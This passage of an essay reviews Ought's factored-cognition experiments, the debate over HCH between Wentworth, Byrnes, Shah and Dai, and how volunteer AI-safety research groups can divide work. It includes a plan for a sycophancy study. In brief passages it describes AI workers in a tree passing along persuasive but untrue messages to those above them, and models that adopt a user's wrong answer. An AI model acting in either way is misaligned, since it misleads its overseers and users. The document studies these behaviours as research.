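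The model's largest omission is insight. It treats 39 minutes split into pieces of six minutes or less as equal to 39 uninterrupted minutes. If finding the right approach takes 15 minutes of unbroken thought, no ten-minute player will find it, although the first three twenty-minute players would each have just enough time. The model also leaves out errors, so it counts work built on faulty reasoning as progress. Finally, it assumes that all players are equally skilled, but a strong player may read the notes in a minute and finish a problem that the previous six could not solve.

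It also assumes that a lone worker never gets worse over time. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, drop that assumption for AI agents, whose error rate tends to rise as their context fills up. In their invented example, an agent checks a ledger one entry at a time, with an error rate of about 1 percent on the first entry and 5 percent by the 22nd. Their figures imply that one agent would check 20 entries without a mistake 57 percent of the time. Four agents checking five entries each would do so 71 percent of the time, even after losses at the handovers. In a real test of a similar task, Anchan and Sen predicted that splitting would help beyond about ten entries, and it did at 20, 50 and 100.

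## Whether the results show a limit of people or of the setup

The groups that got stuck in Ought's experiments may have run into a limit on how well people can split up thinking, or they may just have been strangers with too little time and practice. In 2022 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the limit was in people, and that anyone who had worked at an ordinary company for a while could have predicted this.

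Wentworth called the post a rant, and the AI Alignment Forum's *Ought* page lists it as one. He wanted to state his intuitions openly so that people could argue with them, and warned that his considered opinions were usually kinder. When a reader objected that such rants are one-sided and probably somewhat mistaken, he agreed but thought the benefits outweighed those faults. So parts of the post are deliberately unfair, but its argument is clear enough to test.

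### Wentworth's argument

His main target was HCH (short for "Humans Consulting HCH"), Paul Christiano's proposal for a tree of copies much like the one in Ought's thought experiment. Wentworth called it the Infinite Bureaucracy, and regarded Ought's relay as a test of the idea. The argument has four premises:

1. People are bad at splitting cognitive problems into small pieces that others can solve separately.
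2. Ordinary companies show this every day.
3. Ought's relay confirmed it.
4. An alignment method has to split almost every problem it meets, so one subproblem that people can't split is enough to defeat it.

In one of Wentworth's business examples, a company's owner knows what a contract is for, but only the lawyer knows the law. He expects that an owner who also knew contract law would usually write a much better contract than the two of them together. He had seen this himself with product designers, who did far better if they could also write the code. People have long had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, and he doesn't think they have a good general solution.

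This is one person's experience, but it's hard to dismiss. An owner and a lawyer can talk for hours, and both know they are writing a contract. If splitting works badly even then, it should work worse for someone who gets 400 characters of text and isn't told what the text is for.

A commenter had the opposite intuition, because groups obviously achieve things that individuals can't. Among startups backed by the investor Y Combinator, the commenter said, basically all that sold for more than $100 million had over 100 employees. Wentworth replied that hiring is more a result of success than a cause of it. He said that most of Google's employees don't work on search, which brought in nearly all its income when he last checked, and that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He agreed that a hundred people can do more in a month than one, but wanted to know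 whether they could do as much if no single person did a large chunk of the work.

Another commenter guessed from a handful of projects, mostly in programming, that a team's output grows with the square root of its size. A team of 100 would then produce ten times as much as one person, which is a tenfold slowdown per person. A company might still be willing to pay for that, so the growth of companies doesn't show that splitting up work is efficient.

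Wentworth accepted that some work splits well, such as production lines and competitive markets. But in these cases somebody had already found a good way to divide the work. In *The Plan* (2023) he retold a conversation in which one person says that large groups can only do big things by dividing a problem into parts with narrow channels between them. Another replies that this sounds great if you already have a nice way to divide it. The crowd work studies also suggest this, since strangers did well on pieces that researchers had designed for them.

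The fourth premise is the most powerful and the most specific to alignment. Suppose a research program contains 200 subproblems, and people have an independent 99 percent chance of being able to split each one. The chance that they can split all 200 is only about 13 percent (0.99<sup>200</sup>). One reply was that the model doing the work improves with each round of training, so a tree that fails on a problem in one round may solve it in a later one. That helps only if each round brings some improvement, which is part of what Wentworth doubted.

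### His account of the relay

Wentworth hadn't played in the relay and relied on what a participant told him. In this account, players had five minutes each, though he wasn't sure of the exact figure. They spent the time trying to catch up, constantly repeated one another's work, and found the shared document mostly useless. Eventually one person, supposedly the same one in most games, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in a single turn.

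Wentworth thought this basically matched the official write-up, and it partly does. Goldhaber and Evans also described messy documents, and the player who commented under their post remembered turns spent entirely on reading. But turns lasted ten minutes, and players built on earlier progress on some problems, such as *Prize Strings* and *Empty Chairs*. The write-up also doesn't mention anyone who repeatedly rescued games alone.

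One player may well have produced most of the solutions. Most participants saw only a few games, so two of them could honestly give very different accounts of what happened. If one player did produce most of the solutions, the four successes are even weaker evidence for splitting work into short tasks than they seem.

But the story also weakens Wentworth's conclusion. Someone who could solve a whole problem in one turn was at least twice as fast as Goldhaber and Evans expected a player working alone to be, and the earlier players who made no progress may have been weaker programmers. If so, they failed because they lacked skill, and they might also have failed if each had spent an afternoon on the problem alone.

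The dates are also odd. Wentworth wrote that he first heard about the "then-upcoming" experiment from Christiano in the summer of 2019, and asked what the plan was for when it inevitably failed, but the relay had ended in November 2018. He may have misremembered the year, or Christiano may have meant the experiments on judging answers, which were under way that summer. In the second case, Wentworth predicted the failure of one experiment and later counted the result of another as confirmation.

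He did say elsewhere in the discussion that he would be much more optimistic about splitting up mathematics than anything that touches the real world. Ought's relay used mathematical puzzles. If the players failed because the work was split, they failed on a kind of problem fairly well suited to splitting, but the relay can't establish that splitting was the cause.

### Why engineers keep explaining things to each other

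Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, replied to Wentworth by quoting one of his older posts. He had been on many engineering teams and granted that ten people can design a better and more complex device than any one of them could alone. In his experience, though, they have to explain things to each other constantly, until their understandings of the task overlap heavily.

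Byrnes's reason was that "all abstractions are leaky." An abstraction is a simplified description that lets you use something without knowing how it works inside, and it leaks when the hidden details turn out to matter. At his last job, Byrnes sketched algorithms, read laser and chip specifications, and worked out what users needed, although he wasn't the best person for any of these tasks. Sometimes the best way to solve a laser problem was to switch algorithms, but a laser specialist given only the laser question would have looked for a better laser.

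Byrnes concluded that you can't replace ten people with 100 people who each spend a tenth of the time. Some arithmetic supports his conclusion. Each member of a team of ten has nine colleagues to keep up with, while each member of the larger team has 99 colleagues and a tenth of the time, so the time available per colleague falls by a factor of 110. Companies avoid this by letting most employees ignore most of the others, but then somebody has to know in advance which parts of the work can safely be done separately.

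In an earlier discussion, Byrnes had compared ordinary thinking to a meeting where you sit quietly until someone proposes an idea you tried last week, and then you speak up. Factored cognition, he wrote, is like presenting your report and leaving the room. If something you know becomes relevant an hour later, nobody will hear it. The other person in the discussion, who was preparing a series of posts on factored cognition, had reached a similar conclusion in a different way but replied that the problem wasn't necessarily unsolvable.

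This explains Ought's results better than a general inability to split problems does. The judges who accepted accurate but misleading quotes needed to hear from someone who had read the rest of the review and could say more than a short rebuttal allowed. CrowdCode's designers let workers report mistakes in one another's instructions, a small step toward keeping them in contact. Byrnes gave his view as a reason to work on other things himself, and noted that even the strongest advocates of factored cognition claimed only that it might work. He hadn't changed his mind by March 2026, when he wrote in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* that he had always doubted iterated amplification.

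### Workers who are copies of each other

Rohin Shah had made a pessimistic forecast about hard relay problems, but he was more hopeful than Wentworth about trees of AI systems. He thought companies were a poor guide to such trees.

Shah argued that a company has to train every employee to follow an elaborate protocol, so the cost grows with the number of people, while a tree made of one AI model needs the preparation only once. The tree can therefore use a much more sophisticated protocol for the same budget. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if so much depended on the protocol, proposals should make it more central, and testing it on people should be a high priority. He credited Ought with doing roughly that.

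But Ought never had a protocol to test. Its participants hadn't agreed on norms by the end of 2018, and a year later its staff were still looking for a strategy that judges could follow. We therefore can't infer from the experiments how well a group would do with a good protocol. The experiments are mild evidence that a good protocol is hard to find, since capable people looked for one for more than a year.

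Shah also argued that a bureaucracy much larger than any human organization would have different strategies available to it. If each worker can ask two subquestions and training goes through 100 rounds, the result approximates a bureaucracy of 2<sup>100</sup> workers, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that you could defend any idea by saying that everything changes at some enormous size. Shah agreed that his argument depended on groups getting at least slightly better with each increase in size. He expected that they would, partly because he felt good about small real-world teams compared with individuals.

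Shah thought that people in typical bureaucracies don't seem to pursue the organization's goals, whereas an AI system trained for a task might have no other ambitions. Even copies with ordinary human desires would have less to fight about. Wentworth asked why a model trained to imitate people would be any different from them. Tests of AI agents have since shown that identical workers can still ignore each other's plans, so using copies doesn't remove the difficulty of coordination, even if it reduces office politics.

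Shah and Wentworth came closest to agreeing when they imagined groups of themselves. Shah thought a coalition of Rohins would do much better than one Rohin, provided they had time to get familiar with a protocol and adapt it. Wentworth thought a crowd of Johns would politely refuse to work in a tree and would instead form small teams that met in person, discuss results on forums and offer bounties for solving problems. He expected a small team of Johns to do "way better" than he did alone. Neither doubted that a few able people who know each other can beat one person, but they disagreed about very large numbers of workers who each contribute a little.

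Wentworth didn't entirely trust the exercise, even when he did it himself. He suspected that most people believe a bureaucracy made up of copies of themselves would avoid the usual failures, and that most of them are wrong.

### Conflicting interests or missing information

Wei Dai also objected to Wentworth's use of companies, having earlier found the movie-review results that Evans announced inconclusive. Dai was skeptical of the tree of copies too, but thought Wentworth was far too confident about why it would fail.

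Dai's argument came from economics. To explain why large firms exist or why markets waste resources, economists use models in which people want different things. For example, a supplier exaggerates costs to get a higher price, so the buyer spends time checking, and some deals that would have benefited both never happen. If everyone in the model wanted the same thing, most of these losses would disappear. Copies working for the same person would not have this conflict, and they would supply unlimited free labor for coordination. Dai asked why that still wouldn't be enough.

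Wentworth thought the problem was a lack of information. Even a group with a single shared goal has to work out which contributions helped and which did harm, a problem called credit assignment. He had worked at startups of about 20 people where nearly everyone seemed to want the company to succeed, but they still had plenty of coordination problems.

Another commenter gave an example from a shared house early in the pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do, until they started to charge each other a dollar per "microcovid", a unit of infection risk. They trusted each other to report honestly, but the price still saved a lot of discussion because each person could see from it what a trip would cost the others. Dai agreed that prices are useful in this way, but replied that dishonesty would make the pricing work less well, and that slow, detailed negotiation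 needn't matter in a tree with unlimited labor.

The relay supports Wentworth here. Its players were volunteers with no departments to defend, and they all wanted the right number. When Project Euler rejected their answer to *Step Numbers*, they learned that one of dozens of contributions was wrong, but not which. That is a credit assignment problem in a group with hardly any conflict of interest. Dai may still be right about large companies, and the relay can't test the part about free labor, because the players had only 48 hours in total.

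Wentworth also described how a tree could go wrong without anyone meaning harm. Suppose a worker far down the tree ignores the question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, the worker above passes it on, and so does the next. If enough branches produce such messages, the ones that reach the top will be those people most like to pass on, whether or not they are true. Ought's trees were all far too small to show this. The movie-review judges did tend to believe what they read, which would help such messages spread, but they had no way to start or pass on such messages themselves.

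### What Ought and Goldhaber made of the results

Ought drew much weaker conclusions than either side of this argument. Its remark that factored cognition looked neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard applied only to the question trees. Ought said its work on the relay had mostly been learning how to run informative experiments. The difficulties it listed, such as inexperienced players of uneven skill, were all faults of the setup, although Ought had chosen the setup and had an interest in factored cognition remaining credible.

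Goldhaber seems right that the relay provides little evidence on the larger question. Wentworth's third premise holds only if the relay tested whether people can split problems, but the relay mostly tested whether newcomers could do so on their second or third attempt.

Some of Ought's defenders went further and suggested that failure would be only weak evidence against factored cognition. Shah recalled that Ought had concentrated on the hardest cases to find where factored cognition was shakiest. In another discussion, a commenter said that Ought chose experiments whose success would support a case for safety, rather than ones whose failure would rule the approach out. These accounts fit Ought's ambition to solve hard textbook exercises with people who hadn't read the book. They fit less well with the experiments it actually ran, because a college entrance test and puzzles that take one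 person 90 minutes at most are not the hardest cases. Failure at those tasks by practiced teams with a settled protocol would have counted against the approach, but Ought stopped before it had such teams.

One reader of the relay write-up was interested in comparing work divided among different people with work divided among "versions of you" at different times, which could help settle the question. Goldhaber similarly described a project that he leaves for a week as a relay between past, present and future Ben. In an experiment, a programmer could work on several problems in ten-minute sessions, with a week between sessions on the same problem. Skill, trust and motives would stay the same, so most of the remaining slowdown would come from the interruptions. If the slowdown was nearly as large as in a relay of equally good strangers, the cause would be the short turns. If it was much smaller,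 the cause would be passing work between people. However, the programmer would remember some of the problem after a week, and that memory is part of what strangers lack.

### Which replies help human volunteers

Most of Shah's reasons for optimism don't apply to volunteers, who differ in skill, and nobody can copy the best one. If a protocol takes half an hour to learn, 20 volunteers spend ten hours in total learning it, and each replacement needs another half hour. Ought's relay players averaged less than half an hour of play in total, so the typical player would have left at about the time they finished learning it. Recruiting more people doesn't help either, because 1,000 people who stay for ten minutes each provide about 167 hours of work, all of it from beginners.

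Dai's point about interests carries over better. Volunteers have no salaries or promotions to compete for, although they may care about who gets credit for a result. But relay players also shared a goal, and that didn't help them read a ten-page document any faster. Even unlimited free labor doesn't help when a group is limited mainly by its members' time.

On the other hand, much of Wentworth's argument doesn't apply to volunteers. His fourth premise doesn't hold for them, because they need to finish only the project in front of them. If one part is hard to split, they can give it to one person for a weekend. Wentworth pointed out that a group can in principle do anything an individual can by having one member do the whole job, though he added that groups don't always think of it. Ought deliberately used time limits to prevent this for anything that takes longer than a turn, since succeeding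 that way would have shown nothing about splitting.

Byrnes's objection applies fully to volunteers, because their abstractions leak as much as anyone's. But unlike Ought's participants, they can read the whole problem, stay in touch after finishing their own piece, and speak up when someone else's plan conflicts with what they know. That takes longer sessions. If a project's background takes two hours to read, someone who comes for ten minutes a week needs 12 weeks to get through it and will have forgotten the beginning by the end. A volunteer who spends one evening reading it can start work at the next meeting.

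## What this implies for volunteer research

Unlike Ought's participants, volunteers who do research together usually work for hours at a time and can see the whole project. But they miss weeks, and many leave before the project ends. Anyone could take the next turn when a player left Ought's relay, but in a volunteer team of four, the person who leaves may be the only one who understands the data.

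Some of Ought's findings should carry over to volunteers working in two-hour sessions. People who return to a project have to read what others have done, however long the session is. Mistakes in old work can still go unnoticed, because nobody rereads everything in two hours. Dividing a problem well was hard even for Ought's employees, who had no ten-minute limit. Misleading quotes should matter much less, since a volunteer who doubts one can open the source. The slowdown figures don't carry over, because they come from turns of ten minutes or less.

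None of the experiments timed people who came back to the same project after a week away, so any figure for weekly sessions is an extrapolation. Someone returning after a week remembers the goal, unlike someone new to the project, but has probably forgotten the details.

### How existing programs divide the work

*Crowd Research* (Vaish, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes what may be the largest attempt at open-ended research by volunteers. Over two years, 1,697 people from 62 countries, most of them undergraduates, signed up for three computer science projects led by professors at Stanford, Cornell Tech and the University of California, Santa Cruz.

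Each week, the professor set a goal meant to take five to ten hours, such as interviewing crowd workers or implementing an algorithm. People worked on it for about six days, alone or in teams, and then commented and voted on one another's results. The professor and two assistants read the top-voted results and discussed them in an hour-long video meeting, which began with a recap for anyone who had missed a week. A participant with a good record led work that needed close coordination, such as writing a paper.

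Each project depended heavily on its professor, who understood the whole project and generally spent about two hours a week on it. When the computer vision project's professor went on sabbatical, the project stopped, having published only a preliminary poster.

In a project to build a new marketplace for crowd work, 15 percent of the people who signed up were still active in the group chat after ten weeks. The figure was 29 percent among those who had ever used the chat, so about half never used it. Vaish and colleagues later surveyed 173 active and inactive participants. The most common reason for dropping out was being unable to catch up after exams (53 percent), followed by the time commitment (35 percent) and losing friends or teammates (17 percent).

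This is the closest thing to field evidence that catch-up time drives volunteers away. It is weak, because people who lost interest may also say "I fell behind" to be polite. Still, people fell behind even though the professors gave a recap every week.

The marketplace group published two full papers at leading conferences, with 37 and 28 authors. Reviewers had earlier rejected a 50-author paper, mainly because it covered too many lines of research, and the group split it into several. Vaish and colleagues avoided comparing the effort with an ordinary lab's, because the projects were unusually ambitious and the main goal was to give people access to research.

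AI safety programs for newcomers use much smaller teams. AI Safety Camp's 11th edition, which ran online from January to April 2026, had 27 public projects. Each had a lead who wrote the plan and chose the team, and leads of research projects needed research experience. Teams normally have three to five people, including the lead. The camp asks leads to describe the project's steps, its least ambitious version and a backup plan. Leads may ask someone else to schedule meetings, but they have to step in if this or any other task that could hold up the whole project isn't getting done.

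AI Safety Camp asked team members for five hours a week in 2024 and expected ten by 2026. Five hours may have left too little time to work after catching up, but there are many other possible reasons for the change.

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers and offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR, counted 309 newcomers on 80 projects in the fall 2025 round, or just under four per project. SPAR earlier wrote that a whole team might work anywhere from 5 to 100 hours a week.

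| Program | Team | Hours per person per week | Length | Who holds the whole picture | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd Research | Hundreds of sign-ups per project; smaller teams formed as needed | Median of 10, by participants' own estimate | Up to two years | The professor | Two full papers and three posters; heavy dropout |
| AI Safety Camp, 2026 | Normally 3 to 5 | 10 | 14 weeks | The project lead | $1.4 million in later grants to projects from earlier camps |
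| SPAR | About 4, plus a mentor | 5 to 20 (mentors 2 to 10) | 3 months | The mentor | More than 50 publications; over 800 people supported |

Apart Research, another AI safety organization, holds weekend research sprints. Someone who works 16 hours in one weekend may need to work out where they left off only once, on Sunday morning, while someone who spreads those hours over eight weekly sessions has to do so seven times. But a team whose experiment fails on Sunday afternoon has no time to run it again.

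The survival of these programs shows that people want to join them and donors are willing to fund them, but not that they divide work efficiently. AI Safety Camp commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which estimates that 5 to 10 percent of participants become AI safety researchers because of the camp. The estimate relies mainly on 8 people, out of 101, whose careers plausibly changed direction after the camp. Arb Research didn't try to judge the quality of their research because it considered this too difficult.

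The other results are just as hard to interpret. AI Safety Camp reports $1.4 million in grants to projects that started there, but those grants depended more on what a few teams did afterward than on how the camp divided their work. SPAR reports that the machine learning conferences ICML and NeurIPS have accepted research from its projects. Its 50 publications are about one for every 16 people, or one for every four projects if teams have always been about the same size. None of these figures come from comparing teams with equally able people working alone.

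A group whose members have two hours a week also can't copy these programs unchanged, because half an hour of catching up takes 5 percent of a ten-hour week but 25 percent of a two-hour one.

### Running a group on a few hours a week

The time volunteers need to catch up should determine the length of a session. If a volunteer needs 30 minutes to catch up and 10 to write notes, a one-hour session leaves 20 minutes for work, a two-hour session 80 and a four-hour session 200. Meeting for four hours every other week then gives each volunteer 40 more minutes of work per two weeks than meeting for two hours every week. The advantage disappears if the longer gap raises catch-up time from 30 minutes to 70, which is plausible. A group can measure its catch-up time by having everyone write down when they start reading and when they start working.

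It also helps to keep the same people. Ought's relay players took several attempts to learn how to leave the work in good order for the next person, and a volunteer group that replaces half its members every month will keep losing time while newcomers learn the same thing.

Some people will leave anyway, so Vaish and colleagues recommend giving the same work to more than one person or setting deadlines after which someone else can take over. If each volunteer has a 30 percent chance of disappearing before finishing a piece, two people working on it separately will both disappear only 9 percent of the time, but the piece will take twice as many hours. Duplicating the work is worth the extra hours when everyone else is waiting for that piece. For other work, a deadline is probably enough.

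Money may help too. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a part-time course whose organizers took a deposit of 150 Australian dollars from each participant. They returned 165 to anyone who attended at least 10 of the 14 sessions and finished a project. Nineteen people completed the course, but we can't tell how many would have done so without the deposit.

The people who divide up the work need longer stretches of time than those who carry it out. Ought concluded this when its answer-judging game failed to produce good strategies. In a volunteer group, two people could spend a weekend on the plan before anyone else joins. Similarly, applicants to the 2026 AI Safety Camp had three weeks to improve their project plans with the organizers' help before the search for team members began. This kind of help is scarce. In *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, one of the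 two people who ran the 2024 camp for 159 participants called feedback on proposals the biggest bottleneck.

Newcomers can still contribute ideas, but it's risky to have them write competing plans. Participants in Crowd Research's computer vision project developed separate proposals until the professor chose one team's, and many of the others became discouraged. In later projects, participants did more of their brainstorming together.

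One relay player found a clear next step far more useful than ten pages of notes. A volunteer group should therefore keep a single page that someone rewrites every week, and move old attempts to an optional archive. The page should list what the group has settled, what is still uncertain, and a few next steps with the time and skills each needs. A spoken recap is less convenient because anyone who misses the meeting has to find it in a recording.

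Each piece of work also needs a test that its author can run before handing it over, such as a small case with a known answer, which the *Step Numbers* players lacked. Hidden bugs cause longer delays when sessions are weekly, because a mistake made in the first week and found in the sixth may have spoiled all the work in between.

An experienced person should be available while volunteers are working, because waiting for an answer can waste most of a session. Waiting also held up Ought's two-month tree. A volunteer who gets stuck 40 minutes into a two-hour session and receives an answer the next morning loses the remaining 80 minutes, and has to catch up a week later before using the answer. Help from oracles limited what Ought's experiments could prove, but a volunteer group that only wants the result has no reason to refuse that help.

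### A small study, piece by piece

Suppose a group wants to know whether AI models change their answers when the user states an opinion, which researchers call sycophancy. The group chooses four models and 120 multiple-choice questions with known answers. It asks each model every question four times, each time in a new conversation. The user states no opinion in two of these conversations, favors a wrong answer in one, and favors the right answer in the other. The study collects 120 × 4 × 4 = 1,920 replies.

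The models should get each question twice without an opinion because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. Suppose a model gets 100 questions right the first time. When the user simply asks again, the model switches to the chosen wrong answer on 4 of them. When the user has favored that answer, the model switches on 19. The opinion then explains about 15 of the 19 changes, but a newcomer who had heard only that the study counts changed answers would report all 19.

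The right number of questions also depends on the purpose. With 100 questions, a result of 19 percent has a margin of error of almost 8 points. That is precise enough to establish that the opinion has an effect, but not to rank two models that score 19 and 22 percent. Before the volunteers start writing questions, someone has to decide whether the ranking matters.

| Piece | Self-contained? | What a newcomer must know | Test | Time |
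|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the study | No | Everything | An experienced researcher reads the plan | 6 hours, by the lead |
| Write 120 questions | Yes | The format, two examples, and what makes a wrong answer suitable | Another volunteer answers without seeing the key | 6 sessions |
| Check the questions | Yes | How to report a doubtful question | The lead settles disagreements | 3 sessions |
| Write the script that questions the models | Mostly | The file formats, and that every question needs a new conversation | Run it on dummy models | 3 sessions |
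| Sort unclear replies | Yes | The answer options, but not the user's opinion | Two people sort the same replies | 2 sessions |
| Analyze the results | No | The full plan, including the reason for asking twice | Analyze the dummy models' replies | 2 sessions |
| Write the report | No | Everything | Someone else recalculates the main figures | 6 hours, by the lead |

Even writing questions, which looks self-contained, requires some context. A volunteer who doesn't know the purpose might choose Paris as the wrong answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" Hardly any model will agree with that, whatever the user believes, so the study will make the models look less sycophantic than they are. Sydney would be a much better choice. The instructions need one extra sentence saying that the wrong answer should be one a sensible person might believe. Without it, more than a third of the group's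 working sessions could be wasted.

It's better for someone sorting replies to have less context. For example, a reply might say that Canberra is the seat of government but that many people think of Sydney first. Someone who knows that the user favored Sydney may be too quick to read this as agreement with the user.

The dummy models are short programs with known behavior. One repeats the user's opinion if the user states one and otherwise gives the right answer. The analysis should show that it adopts the user's wrong answer every time. Another always gives the right answer, and the analysis should show that it never changes its answer. If either result is different, the script or the analysis contains a mistake, and the group can find it before using real models.

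Now suppose the group has four volunteers who each work one two-hour session a week. They spend 30 minutes of every session catching up and 10 writing notes, which leaves 80 minutes for work. At four minutes per question, writing 120 questions takes 480 minutes, or six sessions. Checking them at two minutes each takes three more. If the script can't interpret one reply in 12, people have to sort 160 replies. Two people sort each reply, and each spends half a minute on it, so sorting takes two sessions. With three sessions for the script and two for the analysis, the total is 16 sessions.

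If each volunteer comes three weeks out of four, the group gets three sessions a week on average and could follow this schedule:

| Week | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | All four volunteers meet for two hours, and the lead explains the plan |
| 2 to 4 | Each week, two people write questions and one writes the script |
| 5 | Three people check the questions, and the script runs |
| 6 | Two people sort unclear replies; one spare session |
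| 7 | Two people analyze the results; one spare session |

The two spare sessions are a small reserve. If attendance varies randomly, there is about a one-in-eight chance that the volunteers will provide fewer than 16 sessions in weeks 2 to 7. If one of them quits after the first meeting, the other three will need just over seven weeks to provide 16.

The volunteers spend 40 hours in total, including the first meeting. The lead spends 20: six on the plan, two at the first meeting, one a week for six weeks answering questions, and six on the report. Someone who did the same steps without interruptions would need about 33 hours, so the combined 60 hours is a slowdown of about 1.8 times. This estimate leaves out mistakes and the time it takes to learn unfamiliar work, so the real figure would probably be higher.

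If sessions lasted one hour, only 20 minutes of each would be useful, so the group would need 64 sessions instead of 16. At three a week, that would take five months.

The 1,920 short replies will probably cost far less than the maximum of $1,000 per project that AI Safety Camp has budgeted for tools and computing in its next edition. An AI coding agent could write the script in minutes, leaving the volunteers more time for checking. A capable researcher with such an agent could probably finish the whole study faster than the group. So using a group of volunteers makes sense mainly if no such researcher has the time, or if the group also wants to train newcomers.

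### Why citizen science can work in minutes

In citizen science, members of the public help with research, often through very small tasks such as classifying galaxies on Zooniverse or reporting bird sightings to eBird. Neither task requires half an hour of catching up, which seems to contradict the advice to hold long sessions.

Scientists have usually divided up the work before the volunteers arrive. Vaish and colleagues write that the organizers typically fix the goal and the method, and the volunteers fill in the rows of a dataset. A volunteer can classify a galaxy from a picture and a list of shapes, without knowing what anyone said about earlier galaxies, and a mistake won't affect the next person's work. Bernstein quotes the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, who argued in 2002 that this kind of collaboration depends on how well a project divides into parts, how small the parts are, and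 how much it costs to put them together, not on the project's total cost or complexity.

Research often doesn't meet these conditions because the plan changes along the way. In *Crowdsourcing as a Tool for Research*, Law, Gajos and colleagues (2017) describe discovery as often uncertain, iterative and dependent on luck, and find it hard to imagine as a procedure for crowd workers.

Even an open-ended project can include stages that resemble citizen science. Participants in Crowd Research's data science project wanted to test how well crowds make estimates and predictions. They summarized 144 papers and listed 190 possible subjects, which they and the professor narrowed to 50. The professor then supplied a template, and participants wrote 20 questions for each subject, 1,000 in all. A small team of highly motivated participants built the software.

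The sycophancy study can be split up in a similar way. Someone with 20 minutes could read half a page of instructions and write three or four questions, so writing questions requires less catch-up than the 30 minutes in the budget. A group could have people who drop in write the questions and reserve its long sessions for the script and the analysis.

The Polymath Project, in which mathematicians work on proofs together online, is a harder case for this explanation. Its organizers choose the problem, but participants decide how to attack it. Vaish and colleagues cite research showing that nearly all participants were faculty members or doctoral students, and that 86 percent had published papers. They could contribute a short comment because they already knew most of the background. The project's success is therefore much more encouraging for experts with little time than for newcomers.

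### How to test the advice

Researchers could test much of this advice by giving the sycophancy study to 40 teams of four volunteers. Each team would question dummy models whose behavior the researchers had programmed, so the researchers could check each team's results against the correct ones.

A random half of the teams would receive an expert's plan that specifies the pieces and tests. The others would get only the research question and divide the work themselves. Within each half, ten teams would work in one two-hour session a week and ten in two one-hour sessions. Everyone would have the same number of hours, so the researchers could separate the effect of the plan from that of longer sessions. They should add the six hours of planning to the total for every team that received the plan, because a group with a one-off project would have to do that planning too. Another 20 volunteers from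 the same pool would do the study alone, so the researchers could measure the slowdown instead of relying on the estimate of 1.8.

The researchers should record how many minutes pass in each session before a volunteer starts working, how many people leave, and whether the final results are correct. They should count a team that disbands as a failure. If they excluded such teams, an arrangement that drove away most volunteers could look successful because of the few who stayed.

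Forty teams would be enough to detect only large effects on success. Suppose 16 of the 20 teams with a plan get the right results, compared with 10 of the 20 without one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Catch-up times should give a clearer answer, because every session adds a measurement. Dropout could ruin the experiment. If people left as quickly as they did in the Crowd Research marketplace project, only 24 to 46 of the 160 team members would be active after ten weeks, depending on how many got started.

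Existing programs could test one piece of advice with less effort. SPAR could randomly ask half of its roughly 130 teams to keep a one-page summary with next steps, and have everyone log when they stop reading and start working. With so many teams, random assignment should spread the large differences between projects fairly evenly across the two groups. If the summaries help, people who use them should start working sooner, especially after missing a week. Otherwise, teams can stop writing them and spend the time on research.
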